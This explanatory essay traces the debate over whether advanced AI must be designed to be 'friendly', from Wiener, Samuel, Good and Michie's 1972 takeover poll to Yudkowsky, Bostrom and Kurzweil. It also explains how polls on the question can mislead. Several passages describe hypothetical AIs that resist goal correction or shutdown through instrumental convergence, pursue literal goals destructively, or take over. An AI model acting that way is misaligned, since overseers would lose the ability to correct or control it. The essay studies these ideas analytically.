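# Does AI have to be designed to be friendly? The split among experts and the early attempts to measure it

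## What the question asks, and how an opinion count can answer it

Friendly AI is advanced artificial intelligence designed so that its goals, and what it does to pursue them, are good for humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term. He co-founded the Singularity Institute, a non-profit set up in 2000 that promoted research on the subject and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Most researchers now speak of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value.

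Experts disagree about whether anyone needs to do this design work. Some fear that a careless design could lead to human extinction. Others expect a very intelligent machine to turn out well without special effort, doubt that anyone could control its goals, or think it is far too early to try. The disagreement goes back to 1960, before the term existed, and people have tried to count how many are on each side since a poll in 1972. The value of such a count depends on what people commit themselves to by answering yes or no, and on who answered.

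### What "friendly" means here

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defines Friendly AI by its results, as the production of actions that benefit people and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Yudkowsky left open what goes on inside the machine, and did not mean that it should copy the human instinct for friendship. Friendliness in this sense has little to do with manners, since a charming chatbot can have bad goals or no real goals, and a curt machine would qualify if it reliably served people's interests.

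Yudkowsky's Friendly AI is a machine whose own aim is people's good, not a robot bound by fixed rules. The best-known rules of that kind are Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 story: a robot may not harm a human being, must obey orders, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Yudkowsky dismissed them as a literary device. Such rules presuppose a machine that has some other aim and that people must restrain. He also thought designers were nearly certain to make mistakes, so the machine had to be able to learn what people value and correct the errors its makers had built into it. He ruled out any design that is safe only because the machine is unintelligent or misinformed, since it would fail as soon as the machine improved.

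Unfriendly AI is an advanced AI whose goals conflict with human welfare, usually because of careless design rather than malice. One example of harm without malice, in circulation by 2001, was a machine that is told to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and turns the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. Yudkowsky thought people brought up such stories, in which a machine follows an order literally but misses its intent, more often than their likelihood justified.

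In Yudkowsky's glossary, "a Friendly AI" can mean either an AI that someone designed to be Friendly or an AI that is Friendly at the moment. Much of the dispute is about whether a machine could be Friendly without being designed to be.

### Five claims inside one sentence

"AI must be designed to be friendly" combines at least five claims, and a person can accept all but one of them. The number depends on how the position is divided, and MIRI divided its own position in two ways. *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) gave five factual theses and two consequences, while *Four Background Claims* (2015) gave four premises. The division below follows the points on which sceptics disagree with advocates.

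| The claim | Name for those who reject it | What they hold instead |
|---|---|---|
| Machines far more capable than people are possible. | Never | No such machine will exist, so its goals are nobody's problem. |
| Their goals will not be good by default. | Benevolent by default | A machine that clever will be good, or ordinary engineering will make it so. |
| People could not correct a mistake afterwards. | Correctable | Bad goals will show in time, and people will repair the machine or switch it off. |
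| Deliberate design can make the goals good. | Impossible | The danger is real and no design removes it. |
| The work should start now. | Premature | The problem is real and soluble, but only once people know what the machines look like. |

The opening claim concerns both AGI and superintelligence, which are easy to confuse. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can do. A superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field. Someone can believe in AGI but doubt superintelligence. MIRI started from an earlier premise, that humans have one very general ability to solve problems in many different domains. A person who thinks intelligence is a collection of separate skills therefore has a reason to reject the argument at that point. The claim doesn't depend on dates, so someone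 who expects superintelligence in three hundred years accepts it, and probably belongs with the "premature" sceptics.

The most philosophical of the five questions is whether an AI would have good goals by default. The usual argument that it would not relies on the **orthogonality thesis**, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) asked readers to imagine an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to maximise the number of paperclips. One objection is that a truly intelligent being would see what is right and act on it. Bostrom replies that by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being, a machine could be superb at planning and lack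 the faculty needed to grasp them.

That answers the objection, but it does not establish the claim in the table. Orthogonality is about which minds could exist, not which ones engineers are likely to build. Getting from "a clever machine could have bad goals" to "it will have them unless somebody takes care" requires a further premise about how hard good goals are to build. Bostrom briefly suggests that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. He also allows that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit the original's motives. So one can accept orthogonality and still expect benevolence by default, on the grounds that the people who build these machines will be aiming at useful ones.

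Two separate arguments support the claim that people could not correct a mistake, and the first is about speed. A **hard takeoff** is a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within hours, days or weeks, too fast for people to step in. In *What about the Singularity?*, Benjamin Kuipers imagined his own laboratory getting a human-level AI to work around noon on a Friday, then everyone leaving to celebrate with the computers still on. He put electronic speeds at a million to 100 million times those of the brain. Taken at face value, the lower figure would fit about 114 years of human thinking into each hour, though Kuipers noted that a brain does far more in parallel than any computer people could then build.

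The other argument, **instrumental convergence**, does not depend on speed. It is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued existence. An agent with almost any aim for the future can do more to achieve it if it survives. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from changing that aim. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would make fewer paperclips if it were given a new goal. If this is right, a machine with bad goals has a reason to resist repair even if it took decades to build. Bostrom listed exceptions, among them an agent with a final goal about what its own goals should be, such as becoming compassionate. A "correctable" sceptic could use that exception to argue that engineers will simply build machines that accept revision. An advocate of Friendly AI would answer that designing a machine to accept revision is already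 part of designing it to be Friendly.

In 2001, Yudkowsky contrasted the attitude that somebody can always pull the plug on the first version with the rule "get it right the first time". He argued for planning for the worse case, as a bridge engineer does by assuming ten times the expected traffic. He also thought a very fast rise, or hard takeoff, was the most likely course of events, which is a separate reason for the rule. Someone could accept the engineer's caution and still think a hard takeoff improbable, and a yes in a poll would not distinguish that person from someone who expects one.

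Advocates of designing AI to be friendly claimed only that people could learn how to do it. MIRI wrote in 2013 that no one had any idea how to create a self-modifying AI with known, stable preferences, and it made solving that problem its main business. A sceptic may doubt that it can be solved, either on technical grounds or because people do not agree on what is good. Yudkowsky answered the moral doubt by arguing that as long as 95% of the world's population think it bad for an AI to wipe out the human species, designers have at least one definite target. This seems right, but it only rules out extinction and settles little about what a superintelligence should do with everybody who is still alive. People who think the whole project is hopeless may well be more frightened than those attempting it, and may want nobody to build such machines at all.

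Yudkowsky argued for starting now because waiting makes the problem worse. As computers get faster, computing power can substitute for understanding, so building an AI takes less and less insight, and with enough computing power somebody might even produce one by accident. Making the AI Friendly still requires understanding and gets no easier. A "premature" sceptic, however, expects the intervening years to bring knowledge of how the machines actually work, and thinks safety research done without it will be wasted. Yudkowsky's argument does not answer this objection, because it treats progress in computing power as the main thing that waiting brings.

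So a "no" can come from someone who thinks the machines are a fantasy or from someone who thinks they will kill us whatever we do. Adding such answers together can hide broad agreement on the individual claims. Suppose that 40 of 100 respondents accept all five claims and the other 60 each reject only one, with 12 people rejecting each claim. A poll asking whether AI must be designed to be friendly would find that 60% say no, even though each claim, taken separately, has 88% support. Similarly, a person who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all five together only about a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power).

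### How far a percentage can be trusted

Most people who receive a survey do not answer it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher invites 100 experts, 20 reply, and 12 of those call Friendly AI important. The researcher reports 60%. The true share among those invited could be anywhere from 12%, if all 80 of the silent experts would have said "not important", to 92%, if all 80 would have said "important". **Non-response bias** is the error that results when people who answer differ in opinion from those who do not. Here it could push the figure either way, since people who find the subject silly may ignore the invitation, and worried people may be too busy to reply. Inviting ten times as many experts would not narrow the range if the same fraction replied, but a higher reply rate would. With 80 replies, 48 of them "important", the reported figure would still be 60%, but the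 possible range would shrink to between 48% and 68%.

**Self-selection** is the more severe case, in which people put themselves into the count, as on a website where anybody can sign up to a position. Without a list of invited people, nobody can work out even a range as wide as 12% to 92%. Such a count can show that a position has supporters and how they argue for it, but not how common the position is among experts.

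People disagree about who counts as an expert, because nobody has built or observed a superintelligence. AI researchers know how present systems work, but that knowledge may not apply to a superintelligence. People who work specifically on AGI or its risks have thought about the question for longer, but many of them chose that work because they already believed AGI was coming or was dangerous.

A **framing effect** is a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. For example, half of a group might be asked for the chance that advanced AI turns out well, and answer 70% on average. The other half might be asked for the chance that it does not, and answer 45% on average. If the two halves are alike, these averages should add up to 100%, so the extra 15 points come from the wording.

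Another fault is to treat two questions as the same because they sound alike. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI himself, wrote an essay, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), criticizing what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who built advanced AGI would very likely bring about the end of the human race. Many people could call Friendly AI important and still reject that claim. Even the same wording may mean different things to different people. Yudkowsky remarked that twenty futurists would give twenty accounts of friendly behaviour. One may be picturing a machine that runs a city's traffic lights, and another a superintelligence in charge of all the matter in a solar system.

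When respondents give numbers, somebody has to summarise them as a single figure. Suppose five people put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 1%, 1%, 5% and 60% (invented figures). The median, the middle answer when they are put in order, is 1%. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 13.6%. Both are correct summaries, but a newspaper could write a reassuring headline from the median and an alarming one from the mean. The mean depends almost entirely on one person, and would fall to 3.6% if the 60% were 10%. The median would stay at 1% even if the two most worried respondents were both certain of disaster.

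## Early disagreement and the first poll, 1960 to 1973

### Wiener and Samuel

The argument reached print in the journal *Science* in 1960, twelve years before the first poll. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Many people inferred from this belief that a machine must always remain under its makers' control, and so dismissed the writer Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might come to rule mankind.

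Wiener's evidence was a kind of program that learned to play checkers (draughts). A simple game-playing program gives fixed weights to factors such as pieces won or lost and freedom of movement, and chooses the move with the highest total. A learning program also occasionally reviews past games, works out which weights would have fitted the wins best, and uses those from then on. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat its programmer. He concluded that it had escaped from its maker's "completely effective control".

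This is a mild sort of escape, since a programmer who cannot foresee the moves can still switch off the computer. Wiener's case for danger also depended on speed. He allowed that people could probably understand any machine eventually, but they might do so long after it had finished its task, and so not know in time that they should switch it off. He compared people in charge of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he gets no sensation of where his limbs are.

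If people cannot step in, the outcome depends on the instructions they gave the machine at the start. Wiener wrote that they had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt from making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His other example was a learning machine that decides when to launch a push-button war. It would have to train on a war game, because enough real wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity already. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win by those rules at the cost of the country's survival.

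The war machine is the better example of a mistake that nobody could correct. The factory owner's story illustrates a badly chosen goal, but he had six months to check his warehouse, and a nuclear war allows no such check. Neither example requires a machine that is smarter than a person.

Arthur Samuel, an IBM computer scientist whose checkers program had learned to beat him, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from an occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, either specified in advance or derived from those by the programmer's rules. He thought anyone who believed otherwise had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

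This is a fair answer to Butler. It also weakens one of Wiener's comparisons, in which a clever Greek slave ends up running the affairs of his duller Roman master, because a slave has wishes of his own. It does not answer the point about mistaken instructions. The bottle factory has no will either, and it made as many bottles as possible because its owner asked for that. Samuel's premise therefore supports Wiener's worry, since if all of a machine's intentions come from the programmer's specification, a mistake in the specification carries over into what the machine does.

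Samuel's remark about derived intentions adds to the problem. A programmer who writes a goal, and rules for working out intermediate steps towards it, has in a sense written every step without having seen any of them. According to Michie's *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), Samuel's own program, for example, eventually played like a good county player, far better than Samuel did, and so helped to discredit the cruder versions of "you only get out what you put in".

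Wiener clearly accepted two of the five claims in "AI must be designed to be friendly". He thought that a machine's goals won't be good unless somebody takes care over them, and that people may be unable to correct a mistake in time. He was more guarded about whether machines would become far more capable than people. He saw no definite limit to their sophistication, but expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. He assumed that careful people could choose the right purpose, though his remark that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together suggests some doubt. He also wanted people's understanding of their machines to keep pace with the machines' performance, which implies that the work should start now.

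Samuel denied that a machine has any goals of its own that could be good or bad. His argument leaves open whether very capable machines are possible and whether anyone could stop one in time. It implies that design works, because a machine's instructions determine everything it does, and that ordinary programming is all the design required.

Samuel held to this view. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Commenting on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, judged that Wiener's later fears had proved "largely unjustified" and came close to calling them paranoid. But Wiener had warned about machines that act too fast for people to interrupt, and by Samuel's own account computers had mainly been used to store and process information, so twenty years of such use hardly tested the warning.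 Samuel also quoted a line from 1952 in which Wiener, then much less worried, located the danger in "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not in any independent will, the same point about the will that Samuel made against him eight years later.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked at the wartime codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park, was interested in machines that would outdo people at everything. According to a note of his quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he presented the idea in talks in October 1962 and January 1963 and finished the paper in May 1964, though it is often cited as 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966) began by declaring that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. Good therefore wanted the machine built soon, whereas Wiener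 had doubted that faster was always better.

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) quotes Good's short argument in full. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

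Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. That a machine can design a better one does not establish how much better the new machine will be, or whether the next improvement will be as easy to find, so his premises are consistent with both rapid growth and a plateau. Suppose, with invented figures, that every machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself. After fifty generations, the latest is about 117 times as capable as the first. If each gain is instead half the size of the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), capability never rises more than about 21% above where it began.

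Good attached a condition to the phrase about the last invention: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People would learn to control the machine by asking it, but only a machine that was already cooperative would answer honestly and completely. The machine must therefore be somewhat docile before anyone asks, and the condition includes no method for making it so. An advocate of Friendly AI could reasonably say that this half-sentence contains the whole problem. Good accepted that far more capable machines are possible, and by making docility a condition he conceded that it might be missing. He also mentioned that the human race might become redundant, but this was a side issue in a paper mostly about how to build the machine, as the historian Powell (2023) points out in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*.

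### A questionnaire at Lake Como

Donald Michie, one of Good's closest friends from Bletchley Park, was directing machine intelligence research at Edinburgh by 1972. He persuaded the Rockefeller Foundation to host a meeting on the field's social implications at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como, from 11 to 15 June 1972, and put Good's paper before the participants. Powell lists ten participants, all computer scientists from universities and industry except the director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor".

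The group drew up a list of dangers that included losing control of systems too complex to understand, city networks that run themselves with no regard for human values, and help for "political megalomaniacs". They were reluctant to act on these dangers yet. John McCarthy, who had organised the 1956 workshop at which artificial intelligence got its name, thought it was too early to speculate, and expected AI itself to help people understand the consequences of different policies. His view is a clear early example of the "premature" position. In its signed conclusion, the group also said that more time was needed.

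Powell calls this claim that it was too early disingenuous. The participants were happy to forecast the arrival of human-level machines, and Michie knew that a government-backed review by the mathematician James Lighthill was about to turn funding away from his kind of research. Michie's early plans had covered only threats, but by the time of the meeting the agenda also included benefits. The charge seems fairer against Michie, given his circumstances, than against McCarthy's argument, which someone with no grant to protect could make in good faith.

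Michie gave each participant two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. He then used the same questionnaire for a wider poll and published the results in *Nature* in February 1973. The respondents were 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. The shares below for the first question come from *Michie Survey* by AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, which read them off Michie's published graph. The other results come from his text.

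| Question | Answers offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How long until computers show adult human-level intelligence? | A scale from 5 to 50 years, and more than 50 | Split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50; almost nobody expected it sooner |
| What will success do to human intellectual and cultural life? | Enhance it, leave it unaffected, or cause it to atrophy | Most said "enhance" |
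| How great is the risk of an ultimate takeover of human affairs by intelligent machines? | Negligible, substantial, overwhelming | Of those who replied, about half said "negligible", most of the rest "substantial", and a few "overwhelming" |

Michie also asked when the field would produce significant industrial benefits, and plotted estimates of when it would contribute to brain research and when brain research would contribute to it. He wrote that there was no objective basis for such predictions and that one could only record samples of subjective opinion.

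The respondents were more cautious about dates than the reputation of early AI would suggest. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, calculated that almost three quarters of them had named dates that were still in the future in January 2015. That share has since shrunk, because the fifty-year answers pointed to 2022.

### What the takeover figures can support

AI Impacts could not tell whether Michie had run the poll himself. Powell's work in the archives makes it very likely that Michie did, since the questions were those he had used at Serbelloni. Neither Powell nor Michie explains how Michie picked the 67 people. Michie described a poll taken among 67 people, while Powell described a questionnaire distributed to 67, so the figure could be the number who answered or the number who were asked. Either way, the response rate is unknown.

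Michie also gave shares only of those who replied to the takeover question, and did not say how many did. If 40 people replied and 20 of them said "negligible", the true share among all 67 could be anything from 30% to 70%, depending on what the other 27 thought. Even if all 67 had replied and were a random sample, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

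The respondents also had a professional interest in the answer. With funders growing sceptical, one might expect computer scientists to play down the dangers of their subject, yet about half of those who replied would not call the risk negligible. This is only suggestive, because researchers can also make their field seem important by calling it dangerous. The poll is decent evidence that some working computer scientists, and not just novelists and Norbert Wiener, worried about machine takeover in 1972. It cannot show whether they were a majority or a minority.

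Nor can it show how many thought that AI had to be designed to be friendly, because Michie did not ask. A person's estimate of the risk depends on what they expect designers to do as well as on what they think designers ought to do, so people on both sides of the design question could give either answer:

| What a respondent might believe | Likely answer on takeover | Is friendly design needed? |
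|---|---|---|
| Human-level machines will never exist. | Negligible | No |
| Machines would be dangerous without careful design, and designers will take that care. | Negligible | Yes |
| Machines would be dangerous without careful design, and designers may not bother. | Substantial | Yes |
| Machines will be dangerous and no design can prevent it. | Substantial or overwhelming | No, because it would not work |

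Samuel would presumably have answered "negligible" for quite different reasons from those in the first two rows, since he thought a machine had no will and so could not take anything over.

The answer categories also have no place for a small but real risk, so two people who both put the chance of takeover at 3% could have given opposite answers, one thinking 3% tiny and the other thinking it alarming because all human affairs were at stake. The word "ultimate" sets no date, and "takeover" could mean several things to people in the field that year. In the same article Michie described the danger of city dwellers coming to depend on automated telephones, traffic control, banks and hospitals that nobody fully understands or controls any longer. As remedies he suggested audits of computer programs, research on programs that could analyse other programs, and programs to teach the users. A respondent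 thinking of that danger could call the risk substantial without having thought about a machine's goals. Some respondents might not even have minded the outcome. The Serbelloni group listed people merging with intelligent machines into "mixed societies" as a prospect, and said opinions differed on whether it was good or bad.

Another survey of specialists followed almost at once. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. They asked when particular AI products would reach the prototype and commercial stages, and whether the applications were possible and desirable. They also printed a table that AI Impacts believes to be Michie's data. Grace knew of no other survey about the date of human-level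 AI from the next three decades. Specialists answered questions about its risks again in the polls that began in 2009.

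## The claim is stated and disputed, 1996 to 2006

### Yudkowsky changes his mind

In 1996, still in his teens, Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence as soon as possible. He assumed that a mind that clever would work out the right goals by itself, so nobody had to design it to be friendly. He later became the best-known opponent of the view that AI would be benevolent by default.

He described the change years later in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008). As a young technology enthusiast, he had thought the future "indestructible". He came to accept that nanotechnology, the engineering of machines molecule by molecule, might wipe out humanity. But he still believed that if people survived until the Singularity, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, that intelligence would be too smart to go wrong. By 2001 he had accepted Friendly AI as something to take into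 account, but he didn't really believe that anyone could fail at it. He compared himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents happen but doesn't wear a seat belt.

He gave up this belief in late 2002, when he looked back at AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and saw what they would have done, to the extent that they were coherent enough to do anything. He had argued carefully for going ahead at full speed without complete knowledge. He now thought that taking this risk would have killed him, even if his project had been the best one available. So he stopped planning to write code and began telling people that he did not yet know how to build the AI, an admission that he says loses a person a lot of status among AGI researchers.

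Yudkowsky also rejected an argument he had once made, that anyone who delays to work on safety will lose to rivals who don't care about it. He suspected that people who say this can vividly imagine losing a race but not their own mistake killing six billion people. He may have been right about them, but a careless rival would be just as dangerous. In the comments under the essay, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so Yudkowsky was unlikely to finish first. Another commenter replied that there is no point in finishing sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome, which could be true even if Legg was right.

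The most energetic advocate of Friendly AI wrote this account of himself six years after the event. It explains why he argued as he did, but his change of mind is not evidence that his later view was right.

### A mailing-list thread in 2000

In September 2000, while Yudkowsky was somewhere between these two views, people were debating the question on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for those who hoped technology would transform human life. In a thread called "Why would AI want to be friendly?", Andrew Lias pointed out that everyone seemed to presume a friendly AI would be friendly in a way that people would recognise. He wrote that an AI that understood friendliness as keeping humanity alive and as happy as possible might rewire everyone's brain so that nobody could feel anything except delirious happiness.

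Lias admitted that this was a science-fiction cliché. His main worry was that any definition of "friendly" might have consequences that people are not intelligent enough to foresee. He also doubted that a superintelligence would necessarily keep wanting to be friendly.

Molloy (2000), replying on 30 September, was not worried. He thought the AI would be more likely to explain the benefits of meditation, and that "AI cyborgs", people who had merged with the machines, would be able to foresee consequences that ordinary people could not. He was alarmed by the "control freaks" who wanted to outlaw AI, and said that getting round them would be the AI's most important job.

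Molloy was at least half joking, so it would be unfair to make much of the details. Still, he gave no reason why a machine that wanted people to be happy would choose persuasion over brain surgery. He was confident because he thought the machine would be clever enough to see the consequences, but Lias's machine sees them and intends them. Lias was close to the "impossible" position, since he doubted that designers could write down the right goal, while Molloy thought they would hardly need to try. We can't tell from these two men how common either view was, even among Extropians.

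### Why a machine would not hit back

Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* the following June. Much of it attacks the way people were debating the question. He argued that people evolved instincts for dealing with other minds when the only other intelligent minds were human, so they apply those instincts to machines and worry about resentment, rebellion and betrayal.

To show what is wrong with this, Yudkowsky imagined somebody punching an AI on the nose. A punched human gets a rush of adrenaline and makes a fist without deciding to. A very young AI might conclude only that it should not stand there next time. A slightly more experienced one might ask whether the punch was necessary for some reason, and whether it should punch itself in the nose every so often. To invent retaliation from scratch, the AI would have to work out that the human punched it on purpose, and that the target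 was "the AI" and not, say, its memory chips. It would also need the concept of an opponent, perhaps from playing chess, and would have to realise that hitting back can change how people behave later. Humans skip these steps because evolution built the reflex into them. Yudkowsky argued that a reflex with so many working parts does not appear in source code by accident.

People often answered that a clever AI would give itself an instinct to retaliate because retaliation is useful. Yudkowsky replied that if hitting back ever served the AI's goals, it could work that out on the spot. Judged by those goals, adding the instinct would be a mistake, because it might make the AI react between 0.01% and 1% faster but would sometimes make it hit back when doing so damaged the goals it already had.

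He made the same argument about selfishness. Human desires centre on the self because natural selection works mainly on individuals. An AI would have no selfish interests to renounce or suppress unless somebody or something put them there. On this view, the fear that an AI would rebel out of long-hidden resentment, as a human underling might, is left over from tribal politics.

The argument works best for a machine that engineers write by hand. Yudkowsky expected an AI to read archives of the Internet and find thousands or millions of hints that humans punch back. In a footnote, he allowed that a fairly stupid AI might copy this behaviour from human literature, or might just as easily burst into tears and accuse its attacker of not loving it. A machine need not feel human resentment, but it could learn something that looks very like it from human writing. The argument also leaves out instrumental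 convergence, an idea Steve Omohundro developed a few years later, which applies even to a machine with no concern for itself.

### Why good goals would not appear either

Malice and kindness are both products of evolution, so the reasoning that a machine would have no built-in malice also implies that it would have no built-in kindness. A lack of malice therefore doesn't make it safe. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a traffic-control AI whose only goal is to reduce congestion in a city. It might start running over pedestrians to keep the cars moving. It would do so because it had never considered that running people over is bad, rather than because it had judged traffic more important than human life.

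Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would no longer need anything from people, so it would stay friendly only if somebody had designed it to. Many people hoped that machines would treat people well if people treated them well, and he agreed that this works between rough equals. Anyone who has to live in a society has a reason not to annoy those who can help or hurt them. This includes an AI that only wants to build a 200-foot cheesecake, and even one that ultimately wants to exterminate humanity. Such an AI would discover cooperation for itself and keep cooperating as long as it benefited from it. But friendship that lasts after it has stopped being useful does not emerge by itself. Humans have it, he thought, because it helped ancestors who could not foresee which friends they would need later.

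This is the central argument that friendliness must be designed, and it is a good one, but it depends heavily on machines getting far ahead of humans. Yudkowsky conceded that AIs would have an incentive to cooperate as long as they remained near the human level and took part in human society. Someone who expects a long period of rough equality can accept everything he wrote about evolution and still think that trade and mutual dependence will prevent conflict for most of that period. But since the cheesecake machine would also behave well during that time, they would have to admit that good behaviour then is poor evidence about what comes afterwards.

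He rejected the proposal to give machines a healthy human selfishness. Other instincts and a sense of the absurd limit selfishness in humans, and he doubted that even the best living evolutionary psychologists knew enough to copy all of this. People usually suggested making the AI value only itself, which would make it selfish in the way a bacterium is.

### A goal system with Friendliness at the top

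Yudkowsky instead proposed a design in which the machine values only one goal, Friendliness, for its own sake. He called such a goal a supergoal. Every other goal is a subgoal, worth pursuing only because the machine predicts that it will lead to the supergoal. Driving to work, for instance, is a subgoal of doing a job, which for many people is a subgoal of earning money.

He gave numbers to show how value passes down the chain. Suppose a machine rates taking some action at 23.75 and not taking it at 8.94, a difference of 14.81. If some earlier event has an 83% chance of leading to the action, that event is worth 83% of 14.81, or about 12.29. If the prediction turns out to be false, the event immediately loses all its value to the machine.

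Friendliness therefore never has to compete with the machine's other goals. Yudkowsky thought a programmer who wanted the AI to concentrate on improving itself would be wrong to make self-improvement a separate goal with a high value of its own, because the programmer wants the improvement only for the good a better AI could do. Under his design, self-improvement is also only a means to that good for the AI, so it has no reason to pursue a self-improvement that would harm people.

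So it is important that programmers can correct a mistake in the supergoal. But a machine that is sure of its goals has the same reason to refuse the correction as the paperclip maximiser. If it has three supergoals and the programmers want to delete one, a future self that pursued only two would do worse by its current goals.

Yudkowsky's proposed solution was to make the AI uncertain about its supergoal. It would treat the goals in its code as its current best guess about something outside itself, as an astronomer treats a theory about a star, so what the programmers told it would count as evidence. In his example, the AI starts out 90% confident that some action is Friendly. It also believes that programmers usually object to unfriendly actions and almost never object to friendly ones. Out of 100,000 possible cases, the programmer correctly objects in 9,000 and wrongly objects in 9. An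 objection therefore raises the chance that the action is unfriendly from 10% to 9,000 out of 9,009, or 99.9%, so accepting correction serves the AI's own goal.

He showed how easily this could fail with imaginary conversations in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI decides to turn the universe into copies of them, and refuses to change its goals because that would mean fewer copies. The programmer patches the system so that it aims at his satisfaction with its goals, and it proposes to rewire his brain so that he is satisfied. A later version understands that his words are only evidence of what he means and agrees to revise its goals, but only after it has converted the American Midwest. In the last version, the AI thinks for a few extra seconds and asks before acting.

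The rewired brain example shows a weakness in the design. Yudkowsky warned that if engineers only attach probabilities to a machine's goals, its real goal may be whatever event adjusts those probabilities, and the machine would then try to cause that event. The goal has to be tied to what the programmer's statement is evidence of, rather than to getting the programmer to make it. He described what this would mean in some detail but had no working system to demonstrate it.

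He also acknowledged a problem with trust. A young AI believes its programmers are reliable largely because they have told it so. If it finds an independent reason to doubt them, their reassurances will not help, because untrustworthy programmers would say the same things. He concluded that programmers must never exaggerate to the AI. If one in five of the statements they call 99% certain turns out false, it will learn to read "99%" as 80%.

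For the same reason, he had little faith in safeguards that an AI would want to get around. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote. He wanted safeguards that the AI itself would agree to. An AI without a human's bias in its own favour should be able to see that, like other new software, it is unreliable. It might then help to build a log of its thoughts that it could not tamper with, which would record any later intention to hide something before the AI could act on it.

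Yudkowsky's proposal for the AI's final goal was more speculative. He divided a human mind into features that practically everyone shares, abilities that vary by degree, and an individual personality. He wanted the AI to combine the shared features and the abilities across all of humanity, leaving out its programmers' personalities. He expected selfish wishes to largely cancel out, because each favours a different person, and altruistic wishes to add up. Until it had worked out this goal, the AI was to cause no involuntary pain, death or alteration, and to try to do what people asked.

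He was fairly optimistic about how much work Friendliness would take. He expected even a project racing for the Singularity to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. This fits how he later described his 2001 self, as someone who had noticed the problem and did not feel that he could fail at it. He soon came to think the problem was much harder, so *Creating Friendly AI* doesn't reflect his later view of its difficulty.

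### Bostrom and Kurzweil

Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gave a shorter, less technical version of the case. He argued that a superintelligence could be powerful enough to shape the future according to its top goal, whatever that was, so its makers should give it a philanthropic one. In his example, a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. He also thought a friendly superintelligence could be trusted to stay friendly, since a friend would not try to become someone who wants to hurt you.

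The same mechanism makes Yudkowsky's machine refuse to have a supergoal deleted, but here it works in people's favour. It would be disastrous if the designers had chosen the goal badly. Bostrom thought superintelligence might help against other dangers, including nanotechnology, and that this might be a reason to want it sooner. Yudkowsky also thought so in 2001.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the most widely read forecaster of the Singularity, was more hopeful. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he took the danger of unfriendly AI seriously and discussed Yudkowsky's work, but doubted that any purely technical strategy could guarantee safety, because a greater intelligence can get round a lesser one's measures. He expected the new intelligence to grow out of human civilisation and merge with human bodies and brains, so that it would reflect human values because it would largely be human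 itself. He therefore thought the best preparation was to promote liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society now.

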